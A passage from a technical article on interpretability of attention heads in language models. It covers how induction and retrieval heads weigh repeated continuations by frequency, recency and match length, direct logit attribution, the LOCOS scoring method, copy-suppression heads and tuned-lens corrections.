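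The discarded sink attention is still worth reporting, because a head with a high lift among non-sink positions may have 95% of its attention on a sink and so contribute little to the prediction. When the models that Wu and colleagues tested made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token.

### Testing for frequency

A score based on the most-attended position can't detect counting. In the induction circuit, adding another Reed reduces the attention on every other position by the same fraction, so their order doesn't change. However many Reeds there already are, the most-attended position stays the same unless the new Reed gets more attention.

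Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve the problem, because Reed can rank first in a share of inputs proportional to its count whether the head splits its attention almost evenly or attends to one occurrence at random.

The quantity to measure is $a(v)$, the total attention on all positions in $J$ that hold the continuation $v$. The estimator that D'Angelo and colleagues derived uses the same kind of sum. The table applies both measures to the history C B B B C, where each letter is a past continuation of the current token, oldest first. "Fading" again means each occurrence has a fixed fraction of the weight of the one after it.

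| Head | Weights, oldest first | Most-attended | Total on B | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | tie | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| Fading by a tenth | 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 | C | 0.60 | 4.9 |
| Fading by half | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13, 0.26, 0.52 | C | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| Latest only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | C | 0 | 1.0 |

The most-attended position holds C for each of the last three heads, although one of them divides its attention almost exactly by frequency. The last column is $1/\sum_j A_{ij}^2$, with the weights scaled to sum to one over the five occurrences. It measures how many occurrences the head effectively reads on a single input, so it distinguishes a head that splits its attention from one that picks an occurrence at random.

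To test frequency against the rival rules, the experimenter varies the counts, distances and match lengths independently and fits

$$\ln\frac{a(B)}{a(C)} = \theta\,\ln\frac{n(B)}{n(C)} + \beta\,\big(\bar m_B - \bar m_C\big) - \lambda\,\big(\bar d_B - \bar d_C\big)$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar d$ are the average match length and distance of each continuation's occurrences. An even split gives $\theta = 1$ and zero for the other two coefficients. If the latest continuation is B as often as C at every count, a head that reads only the latest occurrence gives a $\theta$ near 0. Using a ratio has the advantage that attention on sinks cancels out, so this fit doesn't depend on which positions the experimenter treats as sinks. It does become unstable when either total is close to zero. As with $D$, each history needs a second run with B and C swapped.

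The averages are only a rough control, because the nearest or best-matching occurrence can take most of the attention. Fitting the weights one occurrence at a time is more exact:

$$\ln A_{ij} = \mu_i + \beta\, m_j - \lambda\,(i-j) + \eta\, r_j$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a constant for each input that absorbs the softmax's normalisation, and $r_j$ is the number of times the same continuation had already followed the current token before position $j$. If $\eta$ is zero, as in the two-step induction circuit, the total attention on Reed grows with its count only because there are more occurrences to attend to. A positive $\eta$ would mean that an occurrence gets more attention the more often the same continuation has appeared before it. Later occurrences have a higher $r_j$ but are also more recent, so $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are hard to tell apart unless the gaps between occurrences vary.

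A head that strongly favours long matches or recent occurrences can still have an $\eta$ of zero, so a zero $\eta$ doesn't show that the head follows frequency. It is more useful to check whether $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are small over the match lengths and distances that occur in real text.

### Heads on ordinary text

The scores so far count positions as matches only when their tokens are identical. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, an interactive tool from Anthropic for studying attention heads, to measure the equivalent of prefix matching on ordinary text in Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, but those in middle layers also matched on looser similarities, which the score doesn't count.

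One of these heads matches words that rhyme. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" earlier in the poem, although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. To see why, the researchers broke the attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, which are interpretable directions in the model's internal vectors. The largest contribution came from pairing a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then works like any induction head and raises the probability of a line break. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

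$J$ omits most of the occurrences that such a head reads. A poem might have four rhymes followed by a line break and one literal repeat followed by a comma. The head would then seem not to attend to the only match, when it was following the more frequent continuation, the line break. A researcher who excludes newlines as sinks would also miss the rhyming head's main target.

Heads also do things on ordinary text that a narrow test doesn't reveal. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had found to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When they varied the year, the head responded strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that none of their visualisations had suggested. Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions,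 had no such questions among its strongest examples. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, though the researchers aren't certain that this is a single behaviour. A head that scores well on repeated random tokens may likewise mostly do something else on real text, so its strongest examples there are worth checking before interpreting the score. This has become easier. The code for Anthropic's *headvis* is public, and *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced an online version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

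HeadVis is less suited to the frequency question. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of positions at a time, and they point out that this hides any behaviour that depends on competition between positions. The frequency question is about that competition, since answering it means comparing Reed's total with Shaw's.

Even a correct total may not show what information the head has read. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and stored information about Zambia at that position, and the later head was reading that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. A position labelled "Reed" may also hold much more than the name, and the attention weight can't show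 which part the head passes on.

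## Measuring what a head writes to the logits

A head that attends to "Reed" might copy the name, raise the logits of all surnames equally, or lower the logit of "Reed", with the same attention weights in each case. Researchers distinguish these cases with direct logit attribution, which projects the head's output onto the unembedding vectors of the candidate tokens. Because a head's output is a sum over earlier positions, the projection can be computed separately for each position.

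### The contribution of one position

Let $u_v$ be the unembedding vector of token $v$, which is the row of $W_U$ that belongs to it. Leaving normalisation aside for now, the logit of $v$ is $u_v^\top x_i^{\text{final}}$. The final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs, so the logit splits up the same way:

$$\ell_v = u_v^\top e(t_i) + \sum_{\text{heads } h}\;\sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; u_v^\top W^h_{OV}\, x_j + \sum_{\text{MLPs } m} u_v^\top m(x)_i$$

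Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ as the head reads it. The contribution of position $j$ through one head is therefore

$$c_j(v) = A_{ij}\; u_v^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The factor after $A_{ij}$ is what the head would add to the logit of $v$ if it put all its attention on position $j$. It can be negative, so a position that gets a lot of attention can lower a token's logit.

*Who is In Charge?* (2025) computes this efficiently. It maps $u_v$ back through the head's output matrix once, then multiplies the result with the value vector at each position, which avoids building a full-sized output vector for every position. It then totals the contributions over two sets of positions in the prompt, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also totals them over spans of tokens. The contributions can be totaled in the same way over positions grouped by continuation, with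 the Reeds in one set and the Shaws in another.

A simpler measure multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. Elhage and colleagues used it in their attention diagrams because it makes attention sinks look fainter. But it measures only the size of the vector the head moves, and a large vector may have no effect on either candidate's logit.

### Normalisation and the reference token

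Most transformers normalise the final vector before unembedding it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $\rho_i$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, $\gamma$. The contribution becomes

$$c_j(v) = \frac{A_{ij}}{\rho_i}\,(\gamma \odot u_v)^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the same formula for whole attention layers. (Layer normalisation also subtracts the vector's mean, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is a fixed linear step, which the neighbouring weights can absorb.)

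Because $\rho_i$ depends on the whole final vector, no head has a fully separate contribution. The usual solution is to keep $\rho_i$ at the value it had when the model ran, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls a fixed-scale approximation. The contributions and any bias terms then add up to the logit, which is a useful check on the code. But a head's contribution doesn't show what would happen without the head, because removing a large write would also change $\rho_i$ and rescale the other contributions.

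Within a single prediction, $\rho_i$ is the same for every head and position, so it can't change which continuation a head favours. But it varies between inputs. If $\rho_i$ is 10 after one history and 20 after another, the same write contributes half as much to the logits in the second. A comparison of three repetitions with six should therefore include $\rho_i$.

A head's effect on one logit also has to be compared with its effect on others, because the softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. A head that adds 3 to every logit changes no probability. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, subtracts the average unembedding vector from $u_v$, which shows whether a component raises $v$ more than the average token. This is a weak test, because the average token would make no sense after "Mr". A head that raises all surnames equally would score well for Reed, Shaw and Cole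 alike. To compare two continuations, it's better to use the difference $u_B - u_C$, which gives each head's contribution to $D = \ell_B - \ell_C$ and cancels whatever the head adds to both.

Contributions are also safer to report in logits than in percentages. In the eighteen models Oskin studied, the contributions against the predicted token typically came to about seven times the net total. Suppose the positive contributions to a logit sum to 80 and the negative ones to −70. A head that adds 2 then supplies 20% of the net total but only 1.3% of the absolute total. Oskin found that the choice of denominator alone changes the number of components that seem to account for a prediction from thousands to dozens.

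### The copying score

To test whether a head copies, which is part of their definition of an induction head, Olsson and colleagues used sequences of 25 random tokens. They converted the head's output into its effect on each logit, subtracted the mean effect, and set negative values to zero. The copying score is a ratio that compares the increase for the attended token with the increase for all tokens in the sequence, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They give the ratio's range before rescaling as 0 to 0.5. A simple share would run from 0 to 1, so their denominator presumably counts the attended token twice. In small attention-only models, the score agreed well with a measure of copying based on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit.

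The score has several weaknesses as a test of retrieval. It measures the direction of a head's output but not its size, so a head that adds almost nothing can still get a perfect score. Setting negative values to zero hides suppression, because a head that lowers the attended token's logit gets the same minimum score as one that raises the logits of unrelated tokens. Olsson and colleagues also left out the start token by mistake, so heads that use it as a sink had to attend elsewhere.

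Copying is also too widespread to identify induction heads by itself. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly every head copies a little. The paper therefore selects induction heads by prefix matching alone. This is a reasonable way to find heads that attend to the right token, but it would also include any that lower that token's logit.

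A head may copy something broader than a single token. In models slightly larger than their own, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. A head that partly copies the property of being a surname from "Reed" would also raise the logit for "Shaw".

### Grouping contributions by continuation

Suppose the current token has occurred four times before, followed by B three times and by C once. A head puts 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 of its attention on the three B's and 0.30 on the C. The remaining 0.25 goes to a sink and adds nothing. For each unit of attention, the head adds 8 to the logit of the token it attends to and 1 to the logit of the other candidate, perhaps because B and C are both surnames.

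| Continuation read | Attention | Added to B | Added to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| Total | 0.75 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The head adds more to B's logit than to C's, even though C holds the most-attended position. Under a measure based on that position, such as the retrieval score, the head would count as retrieving C. The head's contribution to $D$ is 1.05, which multiplies the odds of B against C by about 2.9. Each occurrence also adds to the other candidate's logit, but this only narrows the gap, since $D$ depends on the difference between 8 and 1: $7 \times (0.45 - 0.30) = 1.05$.

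In this example, total attention would also have given the right answer, because the head writes equally strongly from every occurrence. Real heads may write more strongly from some occurrences than from others. If the head added more than 11.5 to C's logit per unit of attention on C, it would raise C's logit more than B's with the same attention weights. This could happen because the head generally favors the token C, an effect that could be removed by running each history again with B and C swapped.

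Write strength could also depend on frequency. Attention in earlier layers could record at the third B that two others came before it, and the OV circuit might turn that record into a larger write. To check, a researcher can divide each $c_j(v)$ by $A_{ij}$ and see whether the result rises with $r_j$, the number of times the same continuation had already followed the current token. The coefficient $\eta$ measures the same effect only in attention, so a head with an $\eta$ of zero could still favour the frequent continuation by more than its share of the occurrences.

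### Logit-Contribution Scoring

A head can also attend to one token and raise the logit of another. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing to Yuki's logit, while another puts only 0.08 there and adds 1.3. Ranking these heads by attention would place the first above the second, even though only the second contributes to the answer.

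Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), works on texts with a planted fact, the needle. It adds up a head's contributions to the correct answer from the needle, then subtracts what an average stretch of the remaining text of the same length contributes:

$$S_h = \underset{\text{answer steps}}{\text{mean}}\left[\;\sum_{j \in K} c_j(y) \;-\; \frac{|K|}{N-|K|}\sum_{j \notin K} c_j(y)\right]$$

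$K$ is the set of needle positions, $N$ is the number of positions the head can see, and $y$ is the correct token at that step. The mean covers only trials in which the model answered well enough. Gema and colleagues leave out the final normalisation, so steps with a large $\rho_i$ count for more than they should.

Their worked example, with invented numbers, has a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle adds 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. Scaled down to 12 tokens, 58.3 becomes 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. A head whose contribution is spread evenly over the text therefore scores about zero. A high score means that the head contributes more per token in the needle than elsewhere, but most of its contribution can still come from other text, as over 90% does in this example.

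Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark in which a model has to work out what the needle means to answer the question. After ranking the heads, they ablated the highest-scoring ones and measured how well the model's answers matched the correct ones on 800 other trials. The ablation replaced each head's query with its average, so the head went on writing, but the current token no longer affected where it read. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

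| 50 heads ablated, chosen by | Answer overlap (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| None ablated | 0.401 |
| Random choice | about 0.36–0.40 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score on literal needles | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention only | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

The attention-only version replaces $c_j(y)$ in the formula with $A_{ij}$. It does far better than the retrieval score, so a good part of the improvement comes from summing attention over the needle and comparing it with the rest of the text. Including the write improved the ranking further in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346) and Gemma-3-12B, and made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. It made the ranking worse in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating the top 20 heads ranked by LOCOS left an overlap of 0.369, compared with 0.118 for the top 20 ranked by attention only.

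Gema and colleagues prove that the two versions agree, up to a constant, when a head writes the same amount towards the answer from every position. They suggest that heads that copy literally meet this condition. But such a head adds to the logit for "Reed" when it reads "Reed" and adds little or nothing to it when it reads "Shaw", so the condition holds only among positions with the same token. What the head writes therefore matters even for literal copying when continuations compete.

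### Is the ablation result circular?

LOCOS selects heads that write towards the correct answer, so removing them should lower that answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the lowest scores, all negative, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from outside the needle. If removing any strong contributor were enough to hurt performance, ablating these heads should have done so too, but it had no more effect than ablating random heads.

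This is only a partial answer. A score can also be negative because a head reads the needle and writes *against* the answer, as Gema and colleagues note elsewhere, and removing such a head wouldn't be expected to make the answers worse. Also, a head with an averaged query still reads broadly across the text, so it may keep much of any contribution that comes from scattered positions. A stronger control would remove the entire output of heads with large positive contributions from outside the needle.

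The specificity tests are more convincing. Ablating the top LOCOS heads hardly affected performance on questions such as which country Paris is in, popular trivia, or simple addition and subtraction. In every model, LOCOS achieved the largest gap between damage to retrieval and to these other tasks. But ablating the heads also reduced literal retrieval in five of the six models, though by less than it reduced performance on NoLiMa, so they aren't specific to retrieval by meaning.

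Ablating LOCOS heads also lowered accuracy on tasks that were not used to select them. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. Across six models and two tasks, ablating LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the twelve cases. On MuSiQue, ablating heads chosen by the retrieval score did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1.

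### Adapting the score to repeated continuations

LOCOS requires a single planted fact and a known correct answer, and a history with several continuations of the same token has neither. Treating B's occurrences as the needle and C's as the background would also give a misleading result, because LOCOS scales the background to the needle's length. In the example above, the three B's add 3.60 to B and the single C adds 2.40 to C. Scaling C's one position up to three raises 2.40 to 7.20, which makes C look stronger and removes the difference in counts that the test depends on.

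A version for past continuations would leave the totals unscaled:

$$D_h = \sum_{j \in J}\big[\,c_j(B) - c_j(C)\,\big]$$

where $J$ is again the set of positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current token. For the example, this gives 3.15 from the B's and −2.10 from the C, or 1.05 altogether. The average should include every history, whatever the model predicted. Keeping only those where the model chose B would select inputs on which the heads happened to favour B.

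The background still needs a check, and the control used for attention also works here. When the final token doesn't occur in the history, $D_h$ should fall towards zero. Contributions from outside $J$ are also worth reporting separately, especially those from the extra C that balances the total counts.

### Heads that write against what they read

Some heads attend strongly to a repeated token and lower its logit, as two late heads in GPT-2 did with "Google". In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one such head in detail, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

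The weights support this account. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most, for 84.7% of the vocabulary. The QK circuit matches the token the model is currently predicting with an earlier copy of it for about 96% of the vocabulary. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text remained. Most of the head's effect on the loss comes through its direct contribution to the logits, so direct attribution suits it well.

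The behaviour also appears in other models and on other types of text. On repeated random tokens, the same head lowered the logit of the token that induction would predict more than any other head in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues found weaker examples in Pythia models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined the head that most suppressed a wrongly repeated name in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On average, these heads put 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 of their attention on the name's second occurrence, and their outputs pointed against the name, with projections of −6.2, −2.1 and −7.3.

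A suppressing head could easily be mistaken for one that favours frequent continuations. If other heads raise Reed because it has occurred most often, the suppressing head will attend to the Reeds, and its attention will rise and fall with their frequency. With the attention weights in the table, a suppressing head that writes −5 per unit of attention towards the token it reads would add −2.25 to B and −1.50 to C. Its attention favours B by 0.15, but it contributes −0.75 to $D$.

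This also makes it risky to infer a model's behaviour from a single copying head. Removing the direct effect of the GPT-2 head turned the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't know whether the head forms for that reason, but the result suggests that a model's copying heads may together copy too strongly, with later heads correcting the excess. In one task, the researchers removed three heads that copy a name and measured how much later heads compensated. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, because there was less copying to suppress.

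Attention is not always the main influence on a repeated word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studied a model instructed not to use a certain word. The model attended to the instruction almost equally whether it obeyed or not. When it obeyed, attention layers contributed −1.2 to the word's logit and MLPs contributed +9.7. When it failed, the figures were −0.8 and +12.4, a larger change for the MLPs than for attention.

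### What the direct path leaves out

Direct attribution assumes that whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream unchanged until the end, but later layers can remove it. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight heads in the third layer of a four-layer transformer together erased about 91% of what one first-layer head had written. When the researchers stopped those six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, most of the erasure disappeared.

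Attribution still credits the erased head for predictions. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and the attribution stayed the same. The head writes something close to a constant vector that happens to point towards "bottom", and later heads remove most of it. For each of four prompts, Janiak and colleagues also tested another head with a high attribution, and the unrelated text changed the result greatly.

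They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because such spurious contributions tend to average out across them. For past continuations, swapping B and C produces prompts with different correct answers.

The opposite error occurs when a head acts through later components. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports late heads in a Gemma model that contributed nothing directly to the sign the model wrote. Removing them still changed the output because they acted through later MLPs. The induction head that Gibson and colleagues traced also acts mostly through later MLPs. A $D_h$ of zero therefore doesn't rule out retrieval.

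Both problems are worse in early layers. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, a write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one made in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Direct attribution is therefore more reliable for late heads, and a ranking that includes both early and late heads partly reflects their depth. This matters for induction heads because most of them formed in the first half of the network in the largest models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

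### Correcting for later layers

Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens. For each layer, the method fits a matrix $T_l$ and a constant vector, so that unembedding the transformed residual stream comes close to the model's final prediction. A head's contribution becomes

$$c_j^{\text{lens}}(v) = A_{ij}\; u_v^\top\, T_l\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The constant vector does not affect comparisons between positions. $T_l$ should shrink a direction if later layers usually cancel most of what arrives in it, and enlarge the direction if they usually amplify it.

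On Gemma-3-27B, the high-scoring heads stayed mostly in layers 35 to 60 with the lens correction, so the direct-path assumption doesn't fully explain their position. Two heads in layer 11 scored highly only with the correction and may be early retrieval heads that LOCOS missed. The correction fixed only part of the poor ranking in this model. With many heads ablated, it closed much of the gap to the attention-only version, but ablating the few heads it ranked highest did less damage than ablating the top heads from ordinary LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that where heads attend is a better guide in this model than any linear measure of what they write.

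A tuned lens applies one matrix to every input, so it captures what later layers usually do and can miss what they do after "Mr" in this passage. A matrix also can't represent an MLP that responds only when two pieces of information are present together. And because the lens is trained to predict the final output, it may overstate the effect of a head that writes information merely correlated with the answer.

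To include MLPs, Gema and colleagues used activation patching in two of the models. They ran each model without the needle, inserted one head's output from a run with the needle, and measured how far the correct answer's logit rose against its strongest competitor. The top ten heads in each model were again mostly in late layers, but only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten. LOCOS had also ranked several heads in Gemma-3-12B's first layer highly, but patching did not. Gema and colleagues can't say whether those heads are artefacts or parts of a circuit in which other heads can replace them. They aren't induction heads of the usual kind, which need an earlier layer to mark each position with the token before it.

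## Which occurrence heads choose in pretrained models

The most detailed evidence from ordinary prose is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, where Oskin measured the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on four novels. Saanum and colleagues used artificial sequences to study individual heads in smaller models. Both studies found heads that clearly attend more to some occurrences than to others, and the occurrence that gets the most attention isn't always the latest one or the one with the longest match.

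### Where attention goes on prose

Oskin took 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from the novels and sorted each head's attention by where it landed, leaving out the sinks:

| Where the attention lands | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation further back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
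| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| The token after the latest occurrence | 1.7% |
| The same, but matching on an internal vector | 1.7% |

The 1.7% for the token after an occurrence covers only the *latest* occurrence, so heads may retrieve more than this low figure suggests. In the captain's passage, the category would include attention on Shaw, but attention on the three Reeds would count as attention on nearby tokens. The census therefore underestimates how much attention goes to past continuations, and it can't show how a head divides its attention among them.

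Few heads specialise. In the median head, the largest category accounts for only 23% of the non-sink attention, so a rule for how a head retrieves will usually describe only part of what that head does.

### How much a longer match counts

Oskin also measured distance-matched lift for matches of one, two, and three or more tokens. The last column of the table shows the two-token lift divided by the one-token lift.

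| Head | Reads | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 or more | Factor for the second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by attention | continuation | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | continuation | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 | 8.5 |
| Layer 18, head 2 | continuation | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 5.0 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | continuation | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Layer 15, head 21 | earlier copy | 16.3 | 100.0 | 124.3 | 6.1 |
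| Layer 20, head 23 | earlier copy | 11.1 | 47.4 | 64.1 | 4.3 |

The preference for longer matches is widespread. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 on one-token matches, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times as high on longer ones. D'Angelo and colleagues found the same kind of preference in small trained models.

The factor in the last column estimates how much a second matching token multiplies an occurrence's weight. The estimate is rough because longer matches occur in different places from short ones, often inside stock phrases, but it suggests how differently heads might weigh frequency against match length. In the earlier case of three one-token matches against a single two-token match, the more frequent continuation gets more weight at the average factor of 2.2, but head 0 in layer 18, with a factor of 8.5, would give the longer match nearly three times the combined weight of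 the shorter ones.

A third matching token adds much less than the second, and in that head the lift falls. Farrell found a similar pattern in the small model, where each extra token mattered less the further back it was. So a long repeated phrase doesn't necessarily outweigh a frequent continuation that matches on only two tokens.

### The same copy with different choosers

Oskin tested whether reading from the positions that heads attend to helps predict the next token, since attention alone doesn't show this. The test used a simple rule based on the heads' attention. When the current token has occurred before, the rule finds the earlier occurrence that a group of heads attends to and predicts the token that followed it.

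Sixteen "reader heads" made the best rule. Oskin selected them on one half of the novels and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Thirteen of the sixteen appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22 of the model's 32. Oskin then kept the copying step and changed only how the rule chose the occurrence. The gains below are percentage points of agreement with Mistral's own top prediction, beyond what a baseline predictor achieved alone:

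| How the rule chooses the occurrence | Gain, first test half | Gain, second test half |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 reader heads | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| Best rule based only on the text | at most 0.96 | at most 0.96 |
| Attention summed over all 1,024 heads | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Latest occurrence | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Most frequent continuation | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Random occurrence | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The text-only row covers four rules, including one that picks the longest match and one that uses a learned similarity over the previous eight tokens. Their gains were all between 0.83 and 0.96. Each half contains over 230,000 positions, so the reader heads' choice made the prediction match Mistral's at about 3,700 more positions per half.

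Choosing the most frequent continuation did worst of all on one half, and only slightly better than a random choice on the other. This isn't evidence against frequency, because the baseline already uses counts. Oskin calls it "a fixed lexical forecaster" and describes it as a count of earlier occurrences. If it has already predicted Reed because Reed followed "Mr" most often, choosing an occurrence of Reed gains nothing. Choosing by recency or wording doesn't repeat the baseline in this way. The table therefore shows what each way of choosing adds to counting, and can't show whether heads favour recent occurrences over frequent continuations.

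The baseline can't be exactly the count that the most-frequent chooser uses, since the gain would then be zero. It may, for example, count what followed longer contexts. The overlap between the baseline and this count may also explain why a random choice did better on the first half, since it differs from the baseline more often and so has more chances to add something.

The reader heads' rule applies at about 20% and 10% of positions in the two halves, and agrees with Mistral at 47% and 62% of those positions. If the rule replaces the baseline's prediction there, the baseline alone must have agreed with Mistral at about 39% and 47% of them. By this estimate, counting accounts for most of the agreement and the heads' choice for the rest.

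Adding the heads to the best text-only rule still gained 0.90 and 0.94 points, so they contribute more than better text matching. Summing the attention of all heads gave half the gain or less, so a model-wide average would hide much of what these sixteen heads do.

The test also reduces the attention of sixteen heads to a single occurrence, so it can't detect counting any better than other scores based on one position. The gains show that the favoured occurrence is informative, but they don't show whether the heads also weighted the others in proportion to their number.

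### What the reader heads choose

The reader heads and the longest-match rule chose the same occurrence 44% of the time on one half and 51% on the other. In about a tenth of the rule's predictions, the heads were right and the longest match was wrong. Oskin examined these cases, about 7,100 in all, and found that in roughly four out of five, the occurrence the heads chose shared only the current token with the end of the text. The chosen occurrence was the latest one in only 35–40% of cases. The median distance back to it was 72 tokens on one half and 127 on the other, but a tenth of the chosen occurrences were more than about 700 tokens away.

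The chosen occurrence typically came from the same scene or concerned the same person or thing. After "to pay the", for example, the heads read from "to tell the coach", which came just before in a scene about a chariot. After "said the", they read from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Frequency isn't much use in such cases, because "the" has so many continuations in a few pages of a novel that even the most frequent one may account for only a small share.

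This looks like choice by content, but Oskin notes that cases where the heads disagree with the longest-match rule are bound to involve short matches, and didn't measure how common short matches are among all the available occurrences. If 80% of the occurrences of "the" share no preceding token with the current position, a head choosing at random would produce the same figure. The match lengths alone therefore don't show that the choice isn't random, but the extra agreement with the model does.

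At long range, content seems to help with the choice only when there is also a matching word. In another experiment, Oskin planted a seven-digit code in a long text along with three others in the same format. Oskin then asked for the code using either the word that had introduced it or a description that shared no content words with that introduction. With the code about 1,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered 95% of the description questions correctly. At 32,000 tokens, it answered 6 of 81 correctly, compared with 72 of 81 when the question used the original word. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B answered none of the 82 description questions correctly, compared with 77 of 82 when the question used the original word.

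A more basic problem is that the chooser test doesn't show whether the reader heads influence the model's prediction or follow it. These heads sit in the middle of the network, where earlier layers may already have made one continuation more likely. The suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied attends to whichever token the model is about to predict. A head that behaved similarly would agree with the model's output even if it contributed nothing to it, which would give it an advantage over any text-only rule. Oskin didn't ablate any heads and ran the test on only one model and four novels.

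### Heads that read the first, the last or every repetition

Individual heads can differ in which repetitions of a phrase they attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and examined the induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Head 4 divided its attention roughly equally among all of them. Head 7 had a similar pattern but also attended to the tokens around each continuation.

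Head 4 is the closest match here to the counting head described earlier, which tracks frequency by weighting every occurrence equally. The experiment shows which occurrence a head reads from, but because every repetition continues the same way, it doesn't show which continuation the head would favour if the continuations differed. Recency and match length are also hard to separate, because more recent copies have longer matches. In the seventh copy of a phrase, the match with the sixth extends back through the five copies before it, while the match with the first stops at the start of the text. If matching tokens beyond the first few have little effect, this difference matters mainly near the beginning of the phrase.

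Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it, which the researchers describe as learning to ignore it. A simpler possible explanation is that these heads weight occurrences by match length. Scrambling keeps the same words but changes what comes before each one, so most matches shrink to a single token. The heads would then attend little to the scrambled copy without having learned anything about its reliability. Head 4 could therefore be both counting and selecting, giving equal weight to all the long matches and very little to the short ones.

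Another test used three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times in mixed order. Most of the heads attended to continuations from the same version. Head 7 spread its attention over all versions for the first three repetitions and became selective afterwards. In an order such as A, B, A, C, the first two repetitions have no earlier copy of the same version to select, so only the third can be evidence of a delay. The researchers suggest that the head may be responding to prediction errors, but longer matches could explain the later selectivity. They report results for one phrase in one model and did not ablate any heads.

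### Selecting the right context

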